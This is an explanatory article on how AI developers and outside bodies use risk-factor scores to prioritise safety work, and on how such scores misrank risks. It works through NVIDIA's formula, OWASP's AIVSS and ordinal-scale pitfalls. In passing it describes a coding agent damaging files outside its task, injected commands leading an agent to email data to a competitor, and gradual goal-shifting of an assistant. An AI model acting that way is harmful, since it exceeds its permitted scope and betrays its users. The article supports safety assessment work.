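# Using risk-factor scores to allocate safety effort, and how this goes wrong

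## What a risk-factor score is and what developers use it for

A risk-factor score is a single number for the size of a risk. An assessor rates several features of the risk, such as how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and combines the ratings by a fixed rule. Companies that build AI systems can use these scores to decide which risks get staff, computing power and testing time first. Outside organisations use similar scores to grade the companies.

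Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes code and answers scientific questions. Its safety team lists three ways the model could do harm, rates each from 1 to 5 on three factors, multiplies the ratings and sorts the results:

| Rank | Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model helps someone build a biological weapon | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
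| 2 | The model, working as a coding agent, damages files outside its task | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | The model gives users wrong medical facts | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Risk managers call this kind of table a risk register. The team rates the weapon as the least likely of the three risks, but it ranks first because its other two ratings are so high.

Each row names a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The three rated columns are risk factors. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, in *Risk management* (2018)) uses the word whether the chance is measured or judged, and whether it is expressed in numbers or words. Severity is the size of the harm if it does happen. Detectability is how easily the developer would notice the problem in time to act. Registers usually score detectability in reverse, as this one does, so a high number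 means the problem is hard to notice.

The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring the distance between them, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The gaps between levels can be enormous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" ran up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" covered anything beyond that. A score of 40 therefore does not mean twice the danger of a score of 20.

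The score stands in for expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times the size of its harm, summed over the outcomes. For example, if a hazard has a one in ten chance each year of killing 20 people and a one in a thousand chance of killing 10,000, its expected harm is (0.1 × 20) + (0.001 × 10,000) = 12 deaths a year. Developers use ratings from 1 to 5 because they do not know these probabilities.

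Teams often score a hazard twice, before and after they add safeguards. The second score estimates residual risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows ISO in defining this as the risk that remains after treatment. If the team in the example adds a filter for dangerous biology questions and lowers the likelihood rating from 2 to 1, the weapon's score falls from 40 to 20. This calculation doesn't test whether the filter justifies the lower rating.

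### Where the practice comes from

The multiplication in the register comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and the effects of each failure. The US military documented an early version in 1949, and carmakers later adopted it. In the form that became standard in manufacturing, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it arises) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it). They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000.

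The other common precursor is the risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a label such as "low" or "unacceptable", so an assessor only has to pick a row and a column. The US Department of Defense had added such grids to its system safety standard by the 1980s. A matrix leaves out detection and needs no multiplication, so it is quicker to fill in but coarser. It can also rank risks in the wrong order.

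Neither tool comes with a rule for allocating safety effort. For that, organisations tend to use general guidance on risk management, which is less prescriptive than people sometimes suppose. ISO 31000 sets out a sequence: identify the risks, analyse them, compare the results with criteria the organisation has set, and treat the risks that need it. After the comparison, the organisation may decide to treat the risk, study it further, keep its existing controls, rethink its objectives or do nothing more. Under the standard, it should choose a treatment by balancing the benefits against the cost and effort, and its plan should give the order in which treatments will happen.

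ISO 31000 calls for a risk management process proportionate to the organisation's context and for treatments to be put in order, but it sets no ratio between the size of a risk and the money spent on it. This is sensible, since the largest risk on a list may be one that extra money barely reduces. Saeri and colleagues go further than the standard when they summarise it as advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. ISO's own recommendation is looser, that the standard can help organisations allocate resources for risk treatment.

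NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, comes closer to a simple rule. The risks that an organisation judges highest "call for the most urgent prioritization" and the most thorough management, and low ones may wait. But if an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. The top hazard in a register may therefore be a reason not to release the model, in which case assigning staff to it first would be the wrong response. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

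### Ranking hazards and grading companies

A developer that scores its own risks gives higher scores to worse hazards. Its assessors can see things outsiders cannot, such as test results for an unreleased model. The developer uses the scores to decide where to direct its staff, computing power and testing, and higher-scoring hazards get more of them.

Outside bodies score the developer itself. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarking and protection for whistleblowers. The average scores ranged from 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (F) for Mistral. These scores measure a company's practices, with higher being better, and don't estimate the probability or size of any harm. A company could earn a better grade by handling its latest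 model more carefully, even if that model posed a greater weapon hazard than the last.

The audiences differ too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review from SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) expect regulators to use outside assessments to find gaps in the rules, investors to judge their exposure, and firms that build on a model to see what liabilities they might inherit. These readers want to know which companies to trust. An engineering manager with twelve people and three hazards has to decide how to divide the people among the hazards, and a letter grade for the whole company will not help with that decision.

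### How far developers score their own risks

Developers publish little evidence that they rank risks by score. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are their published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks. None published probability or severity scores for ranking the risks it had identified. Nine monitored between two and four risk domains, drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Most did not explain why they included some risks and left out others.

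NVIDIA and Cohere come close to scoring. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, though Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between the formula and any worked-out scenario of harm. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "Low" to "Very High", but also doesn't do so for particular scenarios. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these two frameworks emphasise risks specific to a domain of use, while most others concentrate on catastrophe. This may partly explain why the two come closer to scoring, since people can judge likelihood from records of everyday failures but mostly lack such records for catastrophes.

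Other frameworks tend to omit either the probability or the severity of harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state what probability of such harm the company would accept. None of the frameworks they reviewed expressed the maximum tolerable risk as a product of probability and severity.

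Most developers publish capability thresholds, which METR found in nine policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches it. Checking a threshold means answering a yes-or-no question about one hazard, such as whether the model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If a developer has one threshold for weapons and another for cyberattacks, the thresholds don't help it decide how to divide its staff between the two.

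Developers do use risk factors to choose which domains get thresholds in the first place, but as a screen and without numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes the practice of its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their frameworks suit risks with four features:

- the model adds danger beyond what existing tools already offer;
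- the harm could be severe and large in scale;
- there is a credible pathway to it;
- it could arrive suddenly or be irreversible.

A screen like this is hard to check. OpenAI and Meta both publish such criteria, but Stelling and colleagues complain that neither company explains why the risks it excluded fail to meet them. A register would at least list the excluded risks with ratings that someone could dispute.

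The finding covers only published documents, and a company may keep a detailed register private. European rules make this more likely. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most advanced models). They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, and a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough. They report on their risk assessment to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, predicts that the code will shift companies towards safer practice, but this could happen without the public seeing any scores.

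The frameworks have also changed since the review. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, though these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. A framework can lack thresholds and still include a ranking, so the count of zero out of twelve, which describes the earlier versions, may not hold for every later one.

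### The case for scoring

People who use scores defend them mainly on practical grounds. A register like the one above takes a few informed people an afternoon, while a full probabilistic model of a single hazard could take a team months. Without a rough score, a small developer would often not compare its risks at all. ISO allows qualitative analysis and lets organisations fit the depth of their analysis to its purpose, the information they have and their resources.

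People can also inspect a score and dispute its parts, which they can't do with an executive's unexplained sense of priorities. Someone who thinks the team has overrated the chance of a weapon can point to the 2 and argue for a 1, which would lower the weapon's score to 20, the same as wrong medical facts. If the team dates and keeps its registers, a later reader can see who lowered a rating and ask what evidence justified it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking and verifying safety work among the uses of risk management, along with ranking efforts to allocate resources.

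A developer has to divide one budget among risks that do different kinds of harm. Fraud costs money, a bioweapon kills people, and the concentration of power damages institutions. Saeri and colleagues put such harms on one severity scale by describing each level for each kind of harm. They concede that the descriptions may not match. For example, authoritarian lock-in is at the same catastrophic level as a million deaths, but they suggest that it might be closer to a hundred million. A mismatch like this distorts the ranking, but others can correct it because the scale is written down, whereas a developer that divides its budget without a scale makes the same comparison privately.

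The strongest argument for scoring AI risks is that data are scarce. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how often components fail, but developers of advanced AI have no such history for the worst harms. The Frontier Model Forum reports that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts. Scoring puts those judgments in a common form. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings over several rounds. This can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently, but it cannot supply the missing history. The study presents its figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. For severe events that are hard to quantify, ISO recommends a combination of techniques,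 which would make a score one input among several.

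## Choosing the factors, the scales and the formula

Anyone who builds a risk score must choose which factors to score, what number to give each level of a factor, and how to combine the numbers before rating any hazards. The register in the previous section scored likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores. Other choices would have been just as easy, and some would have ranked the same three hazards differently.

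Two organisations have published scoring systems in enough detail for a reader to work through them. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases AI models, scores the hazards of its own AI products. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, scores security flaws in AI agents, systems that plan and act through tools such as email or a database.

### NVIDIA's preliminary stage

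Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a method with two stages. In the preliminary stage, which takes place while a product is being designed, an assessor gives the product a level from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three levels becomes the product's score. Some of NVIDIA's examples for each level are:

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
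| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Only answers requests |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
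| 5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

The score determines how much scrutiny the product gets. At levels 1 and 2, engineers document their test results. At level 3 they also document their safeguards, with periodic reviews. Level 4 requires a detailed assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and level 5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

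Using the highest level instead of the average makes a big difference for general-purpose models. Suppose a company offers a model with many undefined capabilities through a simple interface, for no industry in particular. The model gets 1 for use, 5 for capabilities and 1 for autonomy. Its average is 2.3, which would leave it with the engineers, but its maximum is 5, so it goes to the committee.

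Ordinary safeguards don't lower the preliminary score. In Simkin and colleagues' example, the perception software in a self-driving car stays at level 3 even if it works perfectly. A team can lower the score by restricting the product's use. For example, testing a level 5 model under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing anyone from running it outside them may bring it down to level 4. Opinions about how well a filter works therefore affect only the detailed score, which depends on them heavily.

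### NVIDIA's detailed stage

In the detailed stage, the assessor scores each hazard of the product from 1 to 64 with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA calls the first bracket severity and the second observability. The levels have these values:

| Factor | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
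| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The coding agent from the register, which may damage files outside its task, can serve as an example. Suppose the team rates the damage as medium probability (3), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score is 3 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 36. The team then considers four controls, and rates the effect of each:

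| Control | Rating it changes | Score with this control alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter blocks risky commands | Frequency, 3 to 2 | 24 |
| Hourly backups let users restore files | Duration, 2 to 0.5 | 22.5 |
| A person approves large deletions | Speed of onset, 2 to 1 | 27 |
| The system raises an alert for changes outside the project folder | Detectability, 1 to 0.5 | 30 |

With all four in place, the score is 2 × (0.5 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 7.5. The alert halves the detectability rating but lowers the score by only a sixth, because the formula adds detectability to predictability, which stays at 2 while the damage is random. The filter lowers frequency from 3 to 2, which cuts the score by a third whatever the other ratings are, because frequency multiplies the rest of the formula.

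The severity bracket doesn't include the number of people harmed or the amount of money lost. An agent that instantly and permanently deletes one user's holiday photos gets the maximum severity of 4, as does an accident that instantly kills a thousand people. NVIDIA comes closest to measuring the extent of harm when it uses the word "localized" for the lowest level of predictability. The preliminary stage partly makes up for this by rating healthcare and defence as more serious than retail, but that rating applies to the whole product, so it can't separate one hazard of a medical system from another.

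NVIDIA left out counts of deaths and dollars because Simkin and colleagues wanted engineers to compare risks to different principles, such as safety and non-discrimination. Duration applies to any kind of harm, while those counts apply only to some. Simkin and colleagues argue that the relative level of perceived risk across models is more useful than the exact size of any one risk. They also write that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, meaning models more capable than any in existence, when the method took effect in August 2025. Duration may be a tolerable stand-in for severity for a warehouse camera, but it is a poor one for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The formula also tends to rank rare, permanent hazards low.

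The document includes a sample entry for a model that could spread disinformation. The hazard scores 49 before controls and 5 after three are applied. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, limiting the rate of requests slows its onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect.

The formula can't produce 49. Each bracket can equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the two largest products of the brackets are 16 (4 × 4) and 12 (4 × 3). Multiplied by the highest frequency, 4, these give 64 and 48, and no combination gives a score in between.

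The sample controls could bring the score down to 5 only if they worked extremely well. If the starting score should have been 48, changing those three ratings could produce a 5 only if the block on toxic prompts took the hazard from "high probability" to "very low probability". For instance, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48 could become 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. If the starting score should have been 64, even the best ratings for the three controls would leave the hazard at 6.25, because the harm would still be permanent and random.

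The entry is only a template, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA's internal scores contain the same mistake. The template gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell which ratings its writers had in mind. A register should therefore record the rating for each factor alongside the total.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The rating depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit and what damage an attacker could do with it. OWASP argues that the same flaw is worse in an agent. In its example, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into the database behind a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but it may be catastrophic if the tool is an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

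To capture the difference, the assessor scores ten features of the agent. Each gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present:

| Factor | What earns a full 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts |
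| Context | Makes decisions from broad signals about its environment |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

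Two equations turn these into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. An assessor with no evidence uses OWASP's defaults, which are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor. A final score of 9 or more is Critical, 7 to 8.9 is High, 4 to 6.9 is Medium and anything lower is Low.

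In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over many conversations, so that it gives inaccurate answers. Scored as an ordinary software flaw, this gets a CVSS score of only 2.1, because the attack is complex and the direct damage is small. The assistant gets a full 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the flaw's rating from Low to High.

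For a result like this, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than patching the flaw. If the team removed the assistant's long-term memory and its remaining autonomy, the factors would add up to 5 and the score would fall to 5.9.

Leaving mitigation aside, AIVSS is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. The weight on the 10 is the sum of the agent's factors divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. For the online assistant this weight is 0.63, so any flaw in it scores at least 6.3, however trivial. In an agent with a full 1 on every factor, every flaw that attackers are exploiting scores 10.

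This squeezes the scores together. The CVSS scores of OWASP's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10, with seven Critical and three High. The order of the flaws hardly changes in these examples, although OWASP warns that the uplift can greatly reshuffle it. The uplift separates two flaws that were tied on CVSS, ties two that weren't, and swaps one pair of neighbours, both of which end up Critical. A security team that used AIVSS to set priorities would learn that all ten flaws are serious, but not much about which to fix first.

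The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. It multiplies the whole score, and for "strong" mitigation the multiplier is 0.67, so a flaw with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7 (Medium). A flaw with "partial" mitigation can't be Critical. OWASP's worst case of an agent misusing its tools scores 9.9 with weak safeguards and would score 6.6 with strong ones. OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no safeguard fully removes the risk of an agent behaving unpredictably, and it calls the value provisional until organisations report how well safeguards work in practice.

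AIVSS scores are ordinal, so OWASP tells users not to average them across flaws and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. Scores on either side of a boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2, should still be treated differently. This advice covers the use of finished scores, but the formula that produces them adds and multiplies ratings that are also ordinal, which can put risks in the wrong order.

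Version 0.8 is effectively still a draft. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates it to 19 March 2026. OWASP expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), but version 0.8 appears to be the latest as of early December.

### Defining the levels

Two assessors can agree completely about a hazard and still rate it differently if the levels are vague. NVIDIA's frequency scale runs from "very low probability" to "high probability" and gives no percentages or time periods. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests is unlikely for any one user, but a service that handles a million requests a day will see it about a hundred times daily. One engineer could reasonably rate it 1 and another 4, and the second engineer's total would be four times the first's.

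OWASP describes its levels in terms an assessor can check. For tools, the assessor can look at the agent's permissions and score read-only access as 0, write access limited to an approved list as 0.5, and broad authority over cloud systems or databases as 1. With only three levels, though, 0.5 has to cover everything from a single harmless exception to nearly full access.

Clear levels don't help if it is unclear whether they describe the agent or the attack. On OWASP's scale, 0 means that the agent lacks the feature, but OWASP's examples often give 0 to features that the agent may have but that play no part in the attack. In the example about missing logs, natural language and context both get 0 because the fault is a defect in the code. An assessor who followed the definition and gave the same agent a 1 for each would raise the score from 8.3 to 9.2, and the flaw would move from High to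 Critical. A team that adopts AIVSS needs to decide which of the two it is scoring and write the decision down.

### Ways to combine the same ratings

NVIDIA takes a maximum in its preliminary stage and mixes sums with products in its detailed stage. OWASP adds its ten factors. The choice of rule can decide the ranking by itself, as with the three hazards from the register. The biological weapon was rated 2 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 4 for difficulty of detection. The damaged files were rated 4, 3 and 3 on the same factors, and the wrong medical facts 5, 2 and 2.

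| Rule | Weapon | Damaged files | Wrong medical facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Weighted sum (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Weighted sum (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Product | 40 | 36 | 20 |

The weights in brackets apply to likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, in that order. The ratings are the same under every rule, but the weapon comes first under three of the rules, ties for first under one and comes last under another.

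Each rule makes a different assumption about how far a good rating on one factor can make up for a bad rating on another.

**Taking the maximum** means that a good rating on one factor can't offset a bad rating on another. This suits factors that are each enough to justify concern, which is how NVIDIA treats use, capability and autonomy. It doesn't suit the register, where a 5 for the likelihood of wrong medical facts would give the same score as a 5 for the severity of a weapon. A team also gets no credit for improving any factor except the worst.

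**Adding the ratings** lets one point on any factor make up for one point on any other, whatever the rest of the ratings are. NVIDIA's formula adds the ratings inside its brackets, so it treats a harm that builds up gradually and is permanent (0.5 + 2) as equal in severity to one that strikes instantly and soon passes (2 + 0.5).

In a **weighted sum**, the weights determine how much a point on one factor counts relative to a point on another. With weights of 0.6 for likelihood, 0.3 for severity and 0.1 for detection, one point of likelihood is worth two points of severity or six of detection. This rule is the easiest to adjust, so it is also the easiest to manipulate to get the ranking someone wanted. A team should fix the weights before it sees any results.

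A **product** lets ratings offset each other in proportion, so halving one cancels out doubling another. Expected harm works the same way, since a harm that is half as probable and twice as large has the same expected size. Multiplying by difficulty of detection also makes sense if that rating stands for the chance that the developer's checks miss the problem. But a product is very sensitive to changes at the low end of a scale. Lowering the weapon's likelihood from 2 to 1 halves its product but lowers its sum by only one point.

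Multiplying the ratings gives a score proportional to expected harm only if the ratings are proportional to the real quantities. On many scales, each level stands for roughly ten times as much as the one below. Ratings on such a scale should be added, because they act as exponents, and adding exponents is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. A hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 5 would have the same expected harm as one with likelihood 4 and severity 3. The sum is 7 for both, but the products are 10 and 12. A team should therefore choose the scale and the formula together.

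OWASP's formula adds up the scores for an agent's features, even though OWASP calls those features "force multipliers", which suggests that they make one another worse. Powerful tools are far more dangerous in an agent that can use them without asking, but the formula adds the same amount for tools whether or not the agent has any autonomy. The OWASP project is also working on a decision tree, in which an assessor answers a series of questions to arrive at a recommended action. A tree needs no arithmetic, and it can leave out the question about autonomy when an agent has no powerful tools.

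### How many factors to use

Proposals range from a handful of factors to dozens. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports on the Frontier Model Forum's scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale uses three factors: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

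Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose 64 risk factors. They think optimism and first impressions distort teams' judgments of overall likelihood and impact, so they replace those judgments with many narrow questions that evidence can answer. To estimate how likely a system is to be biased, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested it for bias, how diverse its users are and whether similar incidents have happened before.

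Murphy and Matthews sort the factors into seven categories, such as data risks and model risks, and divide each category into likelihood factors and impact factors. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that is both very sensitive and very valuable, it has three impact factors for a data leak, so its impact is at least 4. The assessor then calculates:

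Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

This lets a reviewer check each answer against documents, and lets executives see that a "high" rating rests on, say, a large number of users and no bias testing. A long list also makes it harder to forget a factor.

But the extra factors affect the score less than their number suggests, because a five-level rating reaches its maximum after four relevant factors. A system with four therefore gets the same rating as one with seven. If the 64 factors were spread evenly, each category would have between four and five for likelihood and as many for impact, enough for a troubled system to reach the top of both scales. Murphy and Matthews say that their rule isn't rigid and that expert judgment should come first, which is sensible but brings back some of the subjectivity they set out to remove.

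A long list also makes it more likely that two factors measure the same thing. Murphy and Matthews try to prevent this by splitting broad ideas, such as dividing system complexity into autonomy, which affects how much damage a failure does, and model complexity, which affects how likely a failure is. They accept that some overlap will remain and argue that it matters little because their method adds factors. That holds within likelihood or within impact, but the formula then multiplies the two ratings. If one overlapping feature raises both from 3 to 4, the product rises from 9 to 16.

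The control term in Murphy and Matthews's formula is also flawed. If an assessor gives the controls the top rating of 5, the last bracket becomes zero and so does the risk, even for a system with the worst possible likelihood and impact. The lowest rating, 1, still cuts the risk by a fifth. In OWASP's formula, safeguards can remove at most a third of the score, so the same well-protected product could score zero under Murphy and Matthews's framework and Medium under OWASP's. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework leads to better decisions or fewer incidents.

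A factor helps with ranking only if it varies between hazards. In OWASP's ten examples, opacity gets the full rating of 1 in all ten and autonomy in nine. These ratings raise all the scores together and barely separate them. OWASP may have picked examples that show agents at their most dangerous, but a team can check whether the factors vary in its own register. If every hazard has the same rating for a factor, the team can drop that factor without changing the ranking, whether the formula is a sum, a weighted sum or a product.

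Most developers would probably do best to score three to five factors, using a longer checklist as evidence for each score. The checklist keeps most of what is useful in the 64-factor proposal, and the short formula lets people see why one hazard ranks above another.

### Who should assign the scores

The engineers who built a system know most about how it fails, but they also have reasons to rate its risks low. Murphy and Matthews point out that a high rating can delay a launch or force a team to pay for more controls. The temptation to understate risk is greatest when a team rates its own safeguards, because that rating can greatly change the score in all three systems.

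Simkin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA has too many kinds of models to prescribe controls for each, so engineering teams choose their own, and oversight increases with the preliminary score. For products at levels 1 to 3, the published rules name no approver outside those teams.

OWASP separates the roles more clearly. Developers supply the technical details, security operations and compliance staff describe the existing controls, and the system's owners explain how much the business depends on it. A security lead checks the inputs and interprets the scores. A committee from several departments then uses the scores and its own judgment to class each system as high, moderate or low risk. This may take more staff time than a small developer has, but it can still ask engineers for evidence and have someone else turn that evidence into ratings.

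Murphy and Matthews would have security staff assess security factors, data scientists assess data and model factors, and lawyers assess legal factors. Each group knows its subject, but none sees the whole register, and a cautious legal team's 4 may mean the same as a relaxed security team's 2. The ranking would then partly reflect how cautious each team is. Where a factor applies to every hazard, as severity does, the same people should rate it for all of them, after hearing from the specialists.

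Developers can also use AI models to score thousands of test results cheaply. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, found that AI judges mostly agreed on whether a model had failed a safety test but were less consistent in the risk scores they gave. Human assessors may well show the same pattern, and a team can find out by having two people rate a few hazards separately. If their ratings differ by more than a level, the team should rewrite the definitions before scoring the rest.

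## Checking whether the scores put risks in the right order

Assessors can agree on every rating and still get the ranking wrong. A team sorts hazards by score to put those with the most expected harm at the top, but a smaller risk can rank above a larger one. This error, called rank reversal, can come from the scale, the choice of factors or chance. A team can check for most of the causes before it acts on the list.

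### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

Because ordinal ratings give only an order, a team can number the levels in any way that keeps it. Most registers use 1 to 5. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists other schemes, including one that starts at 0 and one that doubles at each level. Here are the products for the three hazards in the register under four numberings:

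| Numbers for the five levels | Weapon | Damaged files | Wrong medical facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 60 | 80 | 24 |

The assessors' opinions are the same in every row, but the weapon narrowly leads in the first row, ties in the second, scores double the next hazard in the third and comes second in the fourth. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", yet the numbers are only labels for words like these.

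Unless the numbers assigned to the levels are proportional to real quantities, the team should renumber the levels a few ways and see which hazards keep the same rank. Wrong medical facts rank last every time, so that result is fairly reliable. The order of the other two depends on the numbering, so the team should treat them as tied until it has better evidence.

### Very different risks with the same score

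Each level on a rating scale covers a range of values, and every hazard in that range gets the same rating. Analysts call this range compression. On Saeri and colleagues' severity scale, a hazard that would kill 200 people and one that would kill 800,000 are both "severe", although the second would kill 4,000 times as many.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used a risk matrix to rate 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, based on Canadian figures for how common each infection was. They also multiplied each infection's frequency by a number for its severity. Among the infections rated "low", these products ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

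The top level causes the most trouble because it often has no upper limit. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) gives the example of a scale whose highest band covers any disease that makes more than 20% of people ill. A disease that affects 21% of a population would get the same rating as one that affects 90%.

### Larger risks with lower scores

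Range compression hides differences, and multiplying the compressed ratings can reverse them. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The assessor rates each leak from 1 to 4 for size and frequency:

| | Size | Frequency | Score | Oil leaked per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2 (0.1 to 1 litre) | 3 (weekly) | 6 | 26 litres |
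| Plane | 4 (over 10 litres) | 1 (yearly) | 4 | 200 litres |

The car gets the higher score, but the plane leaks nearly eight times as much oil. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week comes to 26.) The plane scores lower because 100 litres gets the same rating as 11 litres would. Rating its frequency as monthly would raise its score only to 8.

Turning numbers into words can also reverse the order of risks. Rozell gives an example with two biological agents that terrorists might use. An analyst rates each agent from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence, then reports 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as medium and 5 or 6 as high.

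| | Agent A | Agent B | Greater threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3, 3, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | |
| Labels | Medium, medium, high | Medium, medium, medium | A |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Product | 54 | 64 | B |

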